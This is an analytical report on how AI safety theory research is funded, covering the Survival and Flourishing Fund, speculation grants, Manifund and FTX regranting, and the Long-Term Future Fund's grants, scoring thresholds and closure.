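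Payor's best-known result concerns cooperation between programs that can read each other's code. Write □*x* for "*x* is provable". Payor's lemma states that if

□(□*x* → *x*) → *x*

is a theorem, then *x* is a theorem too. The proof is short. Anything that is true is implied by its own provability, so □*x* implies □(□*x* → *x*), which by the assumption implies *x*. This establishes □*x* → *x* as a theorem, which makes it provable, and the assumption then yields *x*.

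To apply the lemma, let *x* mean "every program cooperates", and design each program to cooperate if it can prove that □*x* → *x*. The condition of the lemma then holds, so all the programs cooperate, and none has to cooperate first on trust. Andrew Critch, who co-founded the Survival and Flourishing Fund and helped develop the S-Process, published this application of the lemma in 2023. He once worked at MIRI and lists this kind of game theory among his research interests, so at least one of the people behind the fund has firsthand knowledge of the field.

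None of these mathematical results yet gives engineers a way to make a model safer, so a recommender has to bet that later results will build on them. Work in the broad group produces evidence sooner. Simplex, for example, used a theory from physics to predict the geometric patterns that small networks similar to language models would form internally as they tracked a hidden process, then trained such networks and found the patterns. Recommenders with short timelines can fund that work because researchers can already test it on current kinds of networks, which may partly explain why the broad group gets more money.

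Theory groups also cost little to fund. The eight recipients in the narrow count for 2025 received an average of $235,000 each. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* counts 89 recommended organizations in that round, which implies an average of about $386,000. Theory's small share of the money can therefore reflect a shortage of theorists as much as a low opinion of theory among the recommenders. Dovetail's grant will show whether a theory group can make good use of $1 million a year.

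### Other claims on the money

The analysis by cause area assigns 86% of the 2025 money to AI and 7% to biosecurity, so theory mostly competes with other AI work, much of it policy and forecasting. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, received $2.04 million, more than the whole narrow group, and the AI Policy Institute received $1.64 million. In 2026 five organizations each received more than the whole narrow group. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, received the most at $3.68 million, and METR received $2.20 million.

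In 2024 the fund also ran a separate $4.1 million round for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which are mechanisms in or around AI chips that could enforce agreed limits on how people use the chips. Tallinn provided about $2.7 million of that and committed another $900,000 to prototypes through the Initiative Committee. His 2024 spending on this technology was twelve times the narrow theory count for that year's main round. The work closely fits his priorities, and progress is fairly easy to judge because an engineer can build a prototype and have others attack it.

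For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund added three theme rounds, on climate change, animal welfare, and human self-enhancement, each with a budget of $2 million to $4 million. It planned to announce the results by the end of November. Even the smallest budget is about the size of the narrow theory count. The theme rounds have their own recommenders and budgets, so they don't take money directly from theory applicants, though all of them draw on Tallinn's wealth.

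The self-enhancement round also shows that the fund doesn't object in general to research that would take decades to bring benefits. In its announcement, the fund presents enhancement, especially of human intelligence, as a way for people to keep pace with AI, and asks what the next century of it could look like. In 2023 Tallinn gave $700,000 to a team in George Church's laboratory that works on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. If such research led to more capable people, they would still need two decades to grow up. A donor who expected transformative AI within five years, and saw no way to delay it, would have little reason to fund that work.

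Tallinn is trying to delay transformative AI, so policy funding competes with theory less than the grant lists suggest. Money spent on restrictions isn't available to theorists this year, but it could give them the time their work needs. Suppose the chance that transformative AI takes more than fifteen years is 20%, and speed limits on AI raise it to 30%. A fifteen-year research program would then be 50% more valuable without any change in the research.

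## Speculation grants and regranting

A Survival and Flourishing Fund round takes six to eight months, which is too long for a theorist whose salary runs out sooner. Some funders therefore let one trusted person approve a grant alone. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does this through speculation grants, and Manifund, a nonprofit funding platform, does it through regranting, in which individuals get a budget to grant to others on their own judgment. Both help research that most evaluators would turn down, because the applicant needs to convince only one evaluator.

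### How a speculation grant works

Jaan Tallinn or an adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) chooses the "speculators" who approve its speculation grants. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* reports about 40 speculators with a combined budget of about $20 million, up from an initial $4 million, all of it Tallinn's money. Eighteen speculators have made their names public, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Andrew Critch, who have all worked at MIRI. A theorist who applies therefore has at least a few potential backers who know the field.

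Every application to the fund, at any time of year, counts as a request for a speculation grant. Any speculator can then contact the applicant and approve a grant, and is expected to tell the other speculators. Approval can come within a week, though the fund doesn't guarantee a date. Most organizations receive the money within a month of approval. Speculators can also wait until two weeks after a round's deadline, by which time they have seen who else applied.

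The speculation grant counts toward the amount the later round recommends. If the recommendation is larger than the grant, the fund pays the difference, so an applicant with a $50,000 speculation grant and a $120,000 recommendation receives another $70,000. If the recommendation is only $30,000, the applicant keeps the $50,000 and receives nothing more.

The fund also uses the round to adjust each speculator's budget. In its example, Alice has $200,000 and grants $50,000 to an institute. The recommenders' curves later imply that the grant did as much good as $33,000 would have if every dollar had been as valuable as the round's best dollar. Tallinn decides the total to put back into speculators' budgets, which in the example works out to $3 for each $1 of value. This adds $99,000 to Alice's remaining $150,000, giving her $249,000. At that rate, a speculator recovers the full amount of a grant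 if its average dollar is worth at least a third of the round's best dollar.

A grant that the recommenders consider worthless would cost Alice the full $50,000, and a speculator with $400,000 could make eight such grants before running out. The fund explicitly allows speculators to back things that recommenders are unlikely to value, but a speculator who wants to keep any influence has reason to fund what they think the recommenders will like. The score also arrives within months, so for a fifteen-year research program it can reflect only what other people think of the idea.

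Speculators also control entry to the rounds, because few applications reach the recommenders without a speculation grant. A small grant can be enough. Of the 82 speculation grants on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list, 34 were for $30,000 or less, and PIBBSS received a recommendation of just over $1 million after a speculation grant of $20,000. Six entries show no speculation grant, including $600,000 for the Civic AI Security Program, so applicants occasionally get past the requirement, which *Lightcone Commons* plans to drop. People outside the fund can't tell how many theorists applied but never reached the recommenders because they found no speculator.

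### Where speculators and recommenders disagreed

Speculators gave $7.67 million to organizations on the 2025 list. In most cases the recommenders later recommended at least as much as the speculators had given. Seven organizations had received a total of $0.59 million more from speculators than the recommenders thought they should get.

| Recipient | Speculation grant | Later recommendation | Excess |
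|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical Metaphysics Institute | $235,000 | $85,000 | $150,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $434,000 | $289,000 | $145,000 |
| Secure AI Project | $520,000 | $383,000 | $137,000 |
| Vitalism Charity Project | $340,000 | $220,000 | $120,000 |
| Macrostrategy Research Initiative | $80,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| ALLFED | $40,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| James Payor | $210,000 | $202,000 | $8,000 |

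The excess is 8% of what the speculators gave. It compares one person's opinion with those of a dozen others some months later, and neither side had research results to go on, so it isn't an error rate. It also seems to leave out the worst disagreements, because these seven organizations account for the whole $0.59 million and all of them received a recommendation. If recommenders rejected any other speculation grantee outright, the figure excludes that grant.

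Agreement between speculators and recommenders is weak evidence too. A speculator who gives $20,000 may only want the recommenders to consider the application. At least five people were both speculators and recommenders in 2025. The fund removes a recommender's own valuations when it scores that person's speculation grants, but it mentions no such rule for the recommendations.

One approval can matter a lot to a theory group. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute received $495,000 over two years, including its 2024 speculation grant, but would have received $138,000 under the recommenders' judgment alone. The grant records contain nothing about the institute's research, so we can't tell from them whether the extra money was well spent.

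Speculators also gave theory a larger share than the recommenders did. In 2025, the eight recipients in the narrow theory count got $895,000 in speculation grants, which was 11.7% of the speculation money, compared with 5.5% of the recommended money. Speculators may like theory more, but the size of the requests could also explain the difference. An early grant of $200,000 can pay for most of what a lone researcher like John Wentworth asks for, while for a large organization it would be a top-up. Speculation grants supplied about 44% of what the narrow group was due to receive from the fund that year, compared with 22% for all recipients.

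### The FTX Future Fund's experiment

A speculation grant provides money ahead of a funding decision that other people will make later, while regranting usually involves no later decision. The biggest trial of regranting in this field was in 2022 at the Future Fund, the philanthropic fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* announced a first group of 21 regrantors, whose budgets would expire after about six months. By April there were more than 100, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars each. Staff checked their proposals for conflicts of interest and possible harm, usually within 72 hours, and approved them by default if they found no problem.

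Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022) reported in *Future Fund June 2022 Update* that the fund's regrantors had made 168 grants worth about $31 million by mid-June. Regranting was the funding model they were most excited about. It took less than half as much staff time per dollar as their open call for applications, and most of the grants were opportunities they wouldn't otherwise have known about. However, more than half of the regrantors had not yet made a grant.

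The staff also estimated that about 80% of the money went to grants they would probably have been happy to make without deferring to the regrantor, so the regrantors mostly found projects that the staff liked once they saw them. Only about $6 million went to projects where the regrantor's judgment may have made the difference. Such a program would do much more for an unknown theorist in a field the staff respected than for a known theorist in a field they had dismissed. One of the fund's larger theory grants, $1.5 million for alignment research led by Lionel Levine at Cornell, came through the open call.

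All of this was the fund's own assessment after about four months, which was too early to see research results. Staff planned a more systematic review after October. FTX went bankrupt in November, and the fund shut down.

### Manifund

Manifund has run a regranting program for AI safety every year since 2023. Its *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants worth $5.1 million. In 2025, 13 regrantors gave away about $2 million. They included Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, Joel Becker of METR, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project and the independent researcher Richard Ngo. When Manifund announced the first ten, it gave each a budget of at least $100,000 and suggested grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Money can reach a grantee less than a week after a regrantor recommends the grant. Manifund publishes the regrantor's name and reasons with each grant.

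Manifund wants regrantors with good taste in people and projects, and at least five hours a month to look for them. It mostly avoids people who already make grants for a living, since they can usually get a good project funded anyway. It made an exception for Aidan O'Gara of Longview, partly because Longview rarely considers grants under $200,000 and O'Gara could use a regranting budget for smaller or riskier ones.

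The 2025 grant cycle ran until June 2026 and included 146 grants. Three of the projects fit the narrow theory count:

- Larsen, Lauren Mangla and Ryan Kidd gave $80,000 for research on acausal interactions, in which agents affect each other's choices by predicting one another, without any contact.
- Larsen gave $40,000 to a project called "Synthesizing Standalone World-Models".
- Ngo gave $15,000 to a residency run by Groundless Alignment.

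Together these total $135,000, or about 7% of the cycle's money, a slightly larger share than theory received from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025. Gavin Leech also gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, which belongs only in the broad count. Forethought, which researches how to navigate the arrival of superintelligent AI, received $365,000 from five regrantors, much more than all of these combined.

Larsen provided $80,000 of the $135,000. Without those grants, theory's share would have been under 3%. A regranting program has no policy on long-horizon research, and its spending can change completely when one person joins or leaves.

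Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* proposes raising between $2 million and $5 million. With the larger sum, 15 proven regrantors might start with $200,000 each and 20 others with $50,000 each. Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional's last $100,000, because each person knows of a few opportunities that nobody else has noticed. Its *Who we’d like as regrantors* adds that contrarian or controversial views shouldn't rule anyone out. Manifund is also inviting AI company employees to fund part of their own regranting budgets, and its *Why self-fund your regranting?* offers the platform to anyone with at least $50,000 to give. If many accept, a growing share of regrantors will be people who got rich from AI.

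### Twenty chances to hear yes

Suppose a program has 20 regrantors and each has a 5% chance of backing a certain theory proposal. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one backs it is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

An applicant whom 19 out of 20 evaluators would reject is still more likely than not to get some money, whereas a committee that required a majority would almost never fund the same proposal.

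A worthless project also has a 64% chance of being funded if each regrantor has a 5% chance of backing it. Regranting improves on a lottery only to the extent that regrantors are more likely to back good work than bad work, and that advantage shrinks as regrantors are added. The table assumes that each regrantor has a 5% chance of backing a good proposal and a 1% chance of backing a bad one.

| Independent regrantors | Good proposal gets a backer | Bad proposal gets a backer | Ratio |
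|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 5.0 |
| 20 | 64% | 18% | 3.5 |
| 40 | 87% | 33% | 2.6 |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 1.6 |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has about forty speculators, and the Future Fund had more than 100 regrantors. If that many people all looked at every proposal, almost any good one would find a backer, and so would most bad ones. Nobody has time to look at everything, so fewer proposals of either kind find one. Budgets are also limited, so every bad grant leaves less money for good ones.

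Real regrantors don't decide independently either. If the 20 consisted of four groups of five whose members always agreed, there would be only four independent decisions, and the chance of finding a backer would fall from 64% to about 19%. If all 20 always agreed, it would be 5%, the same as with a single regrantor. This matters for long-horizon research because regrantors who all expect transformative AI within five years may all decline to fund a fifteen-year program, even if they disagree about everything else.

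Manifund's regrantors influence one another. Rachel Weinberg and Ryan Kidd gave money to Timaeus because Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, had already funded and endorsed it. Following another regrantor gives a project more money but doesn't improve its chance of finding a first backer, which depends on how differently the regrantors think before they talk to each other.

### The unilateralist's curse

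Some projects can do harm as well as waste money, for example by helping AI companies build more powerful systems before anyone can make them safe. Suppose a project's true value is −1, and each of 20 regrantors estimates it with a random, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1. Any one regrantor has a 16% chance of mistaking the project for a good one, and the chance that at least one of the 20 will is 97%. If they acted on the average of their estimates instead, the chance of that mistake would be about four in a million.

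The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse. When each member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. That person's estimate of the action's value is likely to be too high, even if nobody in the group is reckless or selfish.

The curse poses little danger for most agent foundations grants. If a mathematician spends a year on a definition of agency that leads nowhere, the funder loses a year's salary, and it can accept many such losses in exchange for one important success. The curse is more worrying for work on AI capabilities. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a Manifund regrantor, gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, to pilot a new benchmark. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a review published by Manifund, Jesse Richardson objected that benchmarks of this kind may help companies train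 stronger models. The proposal was confidential, so others had little chance to check whether this one would.

One remedy is to screen proposals mainly for harm and leave the question of merit mostly to regrantors, as the Future Fund's staff did. They found few proposals harmful but admitted that their caution may also have stopped some worthwhile ones. This approach is probably the best compromise for theoretical research, because a reviewer can ask whether a proof might be dangerous without deciding whether it will ever be useful.

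A regrantor can also treat other people's refusals to fund a project as a warning and ask for their reasons. This works only if those people considered the project. In a program where over half the regrantors have made no grants, a project may be unfunded only because nobody looked at it.

If funders must wait for agreement, good projects can go unfunded. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) describes "funder chicken", in which each funder holds back in the hope that another will pay. If a project needs three funders to agree and each has an independent 50% chance of doing so, its chance of being funded is 12.5%. For unfashionable theory, leaving good projects unfunded in this way probably does more harm than regrantors would do by funding bad ones.

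### How past regrants turned out

Manifund has published several informal reviews of its own grants. In one, Richardson, then a new staff member, picked three regrants that had gone well and three that suited the program poorly, and described these judgments as low-confidence. Besides the Epoch grant, the poor fits were $100,000 for the policy group SaferAI and $250,000 from Dan Hendrycks to a publication at the Center for AI Safety, which he runs. Hendrycks disputed the listing of his grant as a poor fit. Austin Chen of Manifund noticed that the poor fits were mostly grants of over $100,000 from a single, very busy regrantor to an organization that already had plenty of money. Small theory grants to people without other funders avoid most of these problems.

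Manifund's best-known success began as work close to theoretical research. In 2023 four regrantors gave $143,000 to the team that became Timaeus, which uses a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to study how structure forms in neural networks during training. Hubinger, the main backer, had mentored the team's leader, Jesse Hoogland, and so knew more about the team than other funders could. The money was the team's first research funding, and Hoogland says it let them start months earlier. Richardson thought later funders would probably have paid for the work anyway.

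In 2026 Timaeus merged into a new organization, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund credits Timaeus with a conservative 20% of that, or $32 million, and calculates a 53-fold return on the roughly $600,000 that Timaeus raised in 2023. At that rate, the regrantors' $143,000 returned $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund had put into regranting altogether. But if Timaeus deserves less than about 14% of the credit, the return is smaller than the program's total cost.

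The calculation also measures success by money raised. The $160 million reflects what Coefficient Giving expects Resolution to do, and may turn out to be too generous. Manifund's other highlights include early support for Apollo Research, the newsletter ChinaTalk and a widely used test of hazardous knowledge in AI models. Most became visibly useful within two or three years. The same kind of review in 2026 would miss a theory grant that needed fifteen years to become useful.

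## The Long-Term Future Fund's small grants to independent researchers

The Long-Term Future Fund took applications from anyone, including people without an organization, whereas Manifund's regrantors look for projects themselves. The fund paid many applicants a salary to do research alone. Its grants averaged about $43,000 over its lifetime, from 2017 to August 2026. It gave many theorists early funding, usually for a year or less.

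### How the fund chose

In its early years the fund ran a few grant rounds a year. *Long-Term Future Fund* (2019) describes one round in which the managers chose grants through a mix of independent voting and discussion. They reopened applications for two weeks during that round because an unexpected donation of about $715,000 had arrived after the deadline.

Asya Bergal, who became chair in 2021, replaced the rounds with rolling applications. The fund would consider requests from $1,000 to $500,000, according to *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime*. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Bergal (2023) guesses that rolling applications gave the fund access to good projects that other funders never saw. They also brought in far more work. In 2020 the fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants, worth about $1.3 million. In the year to March 2023 it received 878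 applications and made 263 grants, worth $9.1 million.

The managers still had other jobs and gave the fund roughly 3 to 10 hours a week. By default, one manager now studied each application and Bergal took a second look. She described the change as one from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". A theorist's chances therefore depended a good deal on which manager got the application.

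When the fund's managers disagreed about a grant, they voted. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) describes a $99,330 grant for websites that introduce people to AI safety. The manager who investigated it was strongly in favor, and it passed even though two others who studied it closely were unconvinced. The fund generally leaned toward making a grant if one manager was very excited and the rest were neutral. That favors unusual research, though less than the S-Process does, because a Long-Term Future Fund manager who strongly supported a grant could be outvoted.

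A former manager, commenting on Bergal's account, thought the lack of time had made the fund insular. Managers relied on their own networks and on other people's impressions of an applicant, so people they already knew were much more likely to get money. Unfamiliar plans for reducing risk took longest to evaluate and were most disadvantaged.

### How much went to conceptual work

*April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers the fund's busiest period, from January 2022 to April 2023. The fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants and accepted 50.0% of applications, not counting those it rejected at a glance. Over the next eleven months, after money became scarce, it accepted 23.7%.

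The 2023 report lists about 260 of those grants individually, worth about $10 million, each with a one-line description. Going by the descriptions, 21 grants worth about $860,000, or 9% of the listed money, were for conceptual alignment research or agent foundations. Including grants that mixed theory with experiments or helped theorists enter the field raises the total to 38 grants and $1.8 million, or 18%. Half of the added money went to PIBBSS and one researcher, Alexander Turner. These shares are rough, because a description such as "independent alignment research" could mean either theory or experiments.

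Even on the narrow count, the Long-Term Future Fund gave five times as much to theory as the Survival and Flourishing Fund did in roughly the same period, from a budget a third of the size. One likely reason is that theorists often work alone, and the Long-Term Future Fund could pay them directly. Another is that several of its managers worked on alignment themselves.

Fourteen of the 21 descriptions give the grant's planned length. The median is six months, and only two are longer than a year.

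### Some of the theorists and what followed

Vanessa Kosoy received one of those two, $100,000 in April 2023. It covered half of a two-year stipend for the work on learning theory described earlier, and MIRI paid the other half. Oliver Habryka, the manager responsible, hadn't engaged much with the central mathematics or found anyone who could explain it simply. He relied on good references and on comments by Kosoy that showed a deep understanding of the alignment problem. He guessed that the research would expose mistaken assumptions about how machine intelligence works and so help other researchers choose between approaches, but he told readers not to trust his specific predictions much. The fund had made Kosoy a similar grant in 2020.

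Habryka knew Turner's research better and disagreed with its direction. The fund first gave Turner $30,000 in 2020 to study when and why AI designs would seek power, and this work produced a set of theorems. It gave similar amounts in 2021 and 2022. In 2023 it approved $115,411 for a team that Turner led and $220,000 for another year of Turner's own work, bringing the total to about $427,000. Habryka regretted the theorems' formal presentation, which had led people to overestimate what they proved. He still ranked these grants among the fund's best of recent years. Turner had found more of interest than Habryka had expected from the approach, and Habryka thought it especially important to reward people who proved him partly wrong.

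By 2023 Turner's team was running experiments that changed a language model's behavior by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity while it ran. The fund paid two members of the team another $40,000 to turn the results into academic papers. Zhang and colleagues worried that better control over models might also make them more profitable and speed up AI development, but on balance they thought the grant was right.

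The fund also started small with Logan Smith and kept extending its support, paying $40,000 every six months for two years. The first grant, in January 2022, was for language model tools to help alignment researchers, and one later that year was for a theory of how a system's values form in response to rewards. Smith then joined a team using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, some of which people can interpret. Hoagy Cunningham, the lead author of the team's paper, also had a stipend from the fund. Anthropic published similar work at about the same time. Linchuan Zhang, a manager at the fund who disclaimed expertise in the area, counted the two efforts together among the most meaningful safety advances of 2023. A senior safety researcher objected that only Anthropic's evidence was strong enough to build on.

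Some conceptual grants didn't pay salaries. Daniel Kokotajlo received $10,000 for a retreat on evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that an agent might have reason to cooperate with distant agents it can never contact, because its own choice is evidence about theirs. Matthew Gray, who evaluated the grant, liked how cheap it was. The fund paid only for travel and housing, and only people who cared about the question would come. Daniel Herrmann received $64,000 to teach less while writing a doctorate on embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Because a doctorate lasts years, Herrmann wouldn't have to find a new salary when the grant ended.

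In September 2022, the fund gave John Wentworth an unusually large one-year grant of $180,000. Alex Altair, who now runs Dovetail, received $8,000 in February 2023 to develop a framework for understanding optimization. Tamsin Leake received $30,000 for six months of agent foundations research and later founded Orthogonal.

At least four of the 21 (Kosoy, Wentworth, Altair and Leake), or groups they lead, later received funding for theory through the Survival and Flourishing Fund or Lightspeed Grants, including $1 million for Dovetail in 2026. The other 17 are mostly less well known, and some probably stopped doing theory. This is to be expected, since the Long-Term Future Fund paid many people to find out whether they were suited to theory work.

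### Short salaries for long research

The fund's median response time was 29 days in the busy period, but its mean over all years was 54 days. To avoid a gap in pay, a theorist on a six-month grant had to reapply after about four months, and so had only that long to produce something. A mathematician might spend that time discovering that a definition doesn't work, which is useful to know but hard to present as an achievement.

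When setting stipends for the fund, Habryka started from the applicant's likely salary in industry minus 30%. He wanted stipends high enough that talented people wouldn't all leave for industry, but low enough not to attract applicants who hoped to get by with little supervision and little visible progress. For quite a long time, a theorist who is stuck on a hard problem can look the same from outside as one who is hardly working.

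Applicants can reduce the risk by choosing questions that give quick answers. Turner and Smith both moved from theory toward experiments while the fund was supporting them, but it would be unfair to attribute this to the need for renewals. Language models were improving quickly in those years, which made experiments easier to run and more relevant. The managers were also willing to renew Kosoy's grant when they couldn't assess the work, but Kosoy had an established reputation, and someone on a first grant would have had much less of one.

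There is still a good case for short grants. Suppose a fund has $4 million, a researcher costs $80,000 a year, and one applicant in ten would do important work if supported for five years. Funding ten researchers for five years each would use all the money and produce one success on average. The fund could instead spend $1.6 million trying out 40 people for six months each, then keep six of them for the remaining four and a half years. If the trials identified exactly who would do important work, the fund would keep all four of those researchers. If the trials gave no information, its choice of six would be random and it would expect 0.6 successes.

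Trials are the better option as long as each person the fund keeps has more than a one-in-six chance of success. The chance among applicants generally is one in ten, so trials don't have to be very informative. But this calculation assumes that people on trial work on the same questions they would choose with a secure salary. If they switch to something that will look good after four months, the fund learns who can produce results quickly but doesn't get to test the slow research it meant to evaluate, because nobody starts it.

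The sum also depends on the fund being able to keep supporting the people it chooses, which this one rarely could. In July 2023 it held just under $1 million, about a month's spending. It could start people off, but it had to hope that a richer funder would take over. Empirical researchers could look for jobs at AI companies or larger nonprofits, while theorists had far fewer options. Zhang believed that Anthropic had hired some of the sparse autoencoder researchers the fund had supported.

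### Why the fund closed

Caleb Parikh, who led the fund at the end, gives his reasons for closing it in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, and stresses that other managers may disagree. Several other grantmakers had set up large programs for technical safety, policy and career changers, so the fund was no longer filling such an obvious gap. The managers also had work they considered more valuable, such as Habryka's on Lightcone Commons.

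Legal constraints also affected which grants the fund considered. The fund belonged to the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, and many of the grants that most excited Parikh were awkward for a charity to make, including grants to individuals, to for-profit companies and for work close to political advocacy. These took a disproportionate amount of time, and Parikh found himself considering only what the charity could comfortably handle. Theorists without an employer needed grants to individuals, though Parikh says most of what the fund supported caused no difficulty.

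He decided against handing the fund to a full-time team under the same name because he thinks the fund's record mostly reflects the judgment of particular people, and that a new team should earn its own reputation.

The managers planned to give about $2.8 million of the remaining money to existing applicants and other longtermist projects, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, and to keep the final say over it. The rest went to the successor. One reader pointed out that in such a small field, many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people who choose them. Lightcone waived its fees on the money, but that doesn't remove this kind of bias. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) puts the last grants in late 2026.

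### The Transformative AI Fund

The successor also accepts applications at any time and still pays individuals. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, grants typically range from $10,000 to $150,000 and rarely exceed $300,000. The fund wants to support projects early and quickly, and to tolerate failure. It expects most grants to achieve little and a few to achieve enough to justify the rest. Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, runs the fund full time, and Parikh advises.

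Full-time staff should answer applicants faster and have more time to investigate people they don't know, which the former manager who complained of insularity had wanted. But Parikh thinks full-time grantmakers spend too little time close to technical work to form deep views of their own, which makes it hard for them to back promising ideas that others overlook or look down on. Bergal had a related problem when she brought in managers she thought weaker. They sometimes wanted to reject grants she considered very good, and she couldn't tell from their summaries when that was happening.

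When an applicant is a theorist with a reputation, the evaluator's time may matter more than their expertise. Even Habryka had to rely on references for Kosoy, and a generalist with enough time can collect references. A newcomer with a strange definition of agency has no references, and so needs an evaluator who can follow the argument.

The new fund's scope does not exclude conceptual work. Its focus areas include technical research without specifying a method, and a mathematician who wants six months to try out an idea fits the description of an early-stage project well, but one in the fifth year of a research program does not. The fund supports existing organizations when they start something new, and Lundin argues for it largely because too few organizations can absorb the money he expects to arrive. A theorist working alone who needs another year's salary is neither starting something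 new nor building an organization, and may have to present old work as a new project.

The fund has also started with only $0.9 million, though it is trying to raise much more. If it gave 9% of that to conceptual research, as its predecessor did on the narrow count, it would provide about $80,000, enough to support one or two people for a year.

EA Funds has promised quarterly reports, with the first due by the end of 2026. They will break spending down by cause area and grant size and explain a sample of grants. Theory and experiments both count as technical AI safety, so the totals by cause area may not separate them. Readers will probably have to go through the grants one by one in EA Funds' *Grants Database* to see how much funding goes to theorists. Giving What We Can, which assesses funds on behalf of donors, plans to evaluate the Long-Term Future Fund in early 2027, once the fund has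 made enough grants to judge.

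## The 2023 funding shortfall and what it did to speculative grants

In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund wanted to fund far more applications than it had money for. It published its scoring thresholds and examples of what it would drop, so outsiders can check whether a shortage affects speculative research more than other work.

### From FTX's collapse to grants on hold

FTX's bankruptcy in November 2022 took a major funder out of the field, and donations to other funds fell as technology shares and cryptocurrencies lost value. The Long-Term Future Fund raised its funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which it would still make a grant. The fund estimated that the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants it had made earlier in 2022. Applications kept rising, from 69 a month in 2022 to 90 a month in early 2023.

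Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, supplied 40% to 45% of the fund's money in 2022. In August 2023, Caleb Parikh (calebp) announced in *EA Funds organisational update* that a temporary match would replace Open Philanthropy's direct support. For six months, Open Philanthropy would add $2 to every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million. Parikh wanted small projects to depend less on one funder and people to feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy. The match excluded gifts from very large funders because the fund might have come to depend on them instead. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy wanted the match to amplify other donors' judgment and warned against reading it as a strong endorsement of the fund.

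The fund's income now depended on small donors, who were giving little. Parikh expected about $120,000 a month from them, which the match would turn into $360,000. The fund could have spent $1 million a month on grants above its bar, so it was short by $640,000 a month, or $3.84 million over six months. Parikh calculated that another $1.27 million in donations would close the gap. This was too low, because the match would stop once donors had given $1.75 million. Linchuan Zhang, posting as Linch (2023), accounted for this limit and for $200,000 of running costs, and asked donors for about $2 million more than they were expected to give.

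Meanwhile, the fund put on hold roughly the lowest-rated 40% of the grants that cleared its funding bar. It had few reserves, partly by choice. It evened out its spending over months but not over years, so a good year for donations lowered the bar and a bad year raised it. Its managers thought donors were better placed to decide when to spend their money, and donors had complained about funds that held on to money. But a theorist living on six-month stipends could face a much higher standard at renewal for reasons unrelated to the research.

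### How a funding bar works

Suppose a fund has $400,000 and six applicants. It estimates each project's chance of success and how much good the project would do if it succeeded, in arbitrary units. It then ranks the projects by expected value per $1,000.

| Project | Cost | Chance of success | Value of success | Expected value per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory project A | $80,000 | 2% | 40,000 | 10 |
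| Testing tool | $60,000 | 80% | 600 | 8 |
| Interpretability study | $60,000 | 50% | 840 | 7 |
| Training course | $100,000 | 75% | 800 | 6 |
| Theory project B | $80,000 | 1% | 40,000 | 5 |
| Workshop | $20,000 | 80% | 100 | 4 |

The full budget pays for all six grants, and the bar is 4. If the budget halves, the fund can afford only the top three, and the bar rises to 7. The fund then loses only 39% of the expected value, because it cuts the weakest grants first.

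A high risk of failure doesn't by itself put a grant below the funding bar. Both theory projects will almost certainly fail, yet one still gets funded after the cut, while the workshop loses its funding even though it will probably succeed. But nobody can reliably tell a 2% chance of success from a 1% chance. If the fund put project A's chance at 1% instead of 2%, its score would fall from 10 to 5, and it would get money from the full budget but not from half of it. The same one-point error about the testing tool would hardly matter.

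The Long-Term Future Fund didn't usually calculate expected values like these. Managers scored applications from −5 to +5, and a grant passed if its average score was above a threshold. The fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023) puts the threshold at 2.0 until November 2022, 2.5 until July 2023, and 2.9 in August.

Raising the average score a grant needs makes it harder for one enthusiastic manager to get it funded. Suppose three managers score a theory proposal and one gives it the maximum of 5. At a threshold of 2.0, the grant passes if the other two average more than 0.5, which is close to the score for a grant that does no good. At 2.9, they must average more than 1.85. A higher threshold works against research that divides the managers, but not against risky research that they all like. Some managers tried to let enthusiasts have more influence. One usually gave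 a low positive score to grants that seemed slightly harmful, so that the scores of colleagues who felt more strongly could outweigh it.

### What the fund expected to drop

The fund's post on marginal grants described 20 fictional projects that the fund might support at different budgets. Parikh ranked six months of real applications by average score and grouped them by how much money the fund would need to reach them. He and Zhang then picked some at random from each group, and Zhang blended them into representative examples. The table gives two examples from each group.

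| Budget for six months | Examples of what this budget would add |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | A theoretical computer scientist looking for new ways that current models fail ($55,000); three weeks of work with a biosecurity group ($4,000) |
| $1 million | A new approach to interpretability ($120,000); a sabbatical that might lead to research on digital sentience ($32,000) |
| $5 million | Help with research on safety evaluations ($75,000); a Spanish translation of a blog series ($15,000) |
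| $7.5 million | A computer scientist's move into agent foundations ($85,000); a project management workshop ($10,000) |
| $10 million | A master's degree in conflict and security ($75,000); travel to present a paper ($2,000) |

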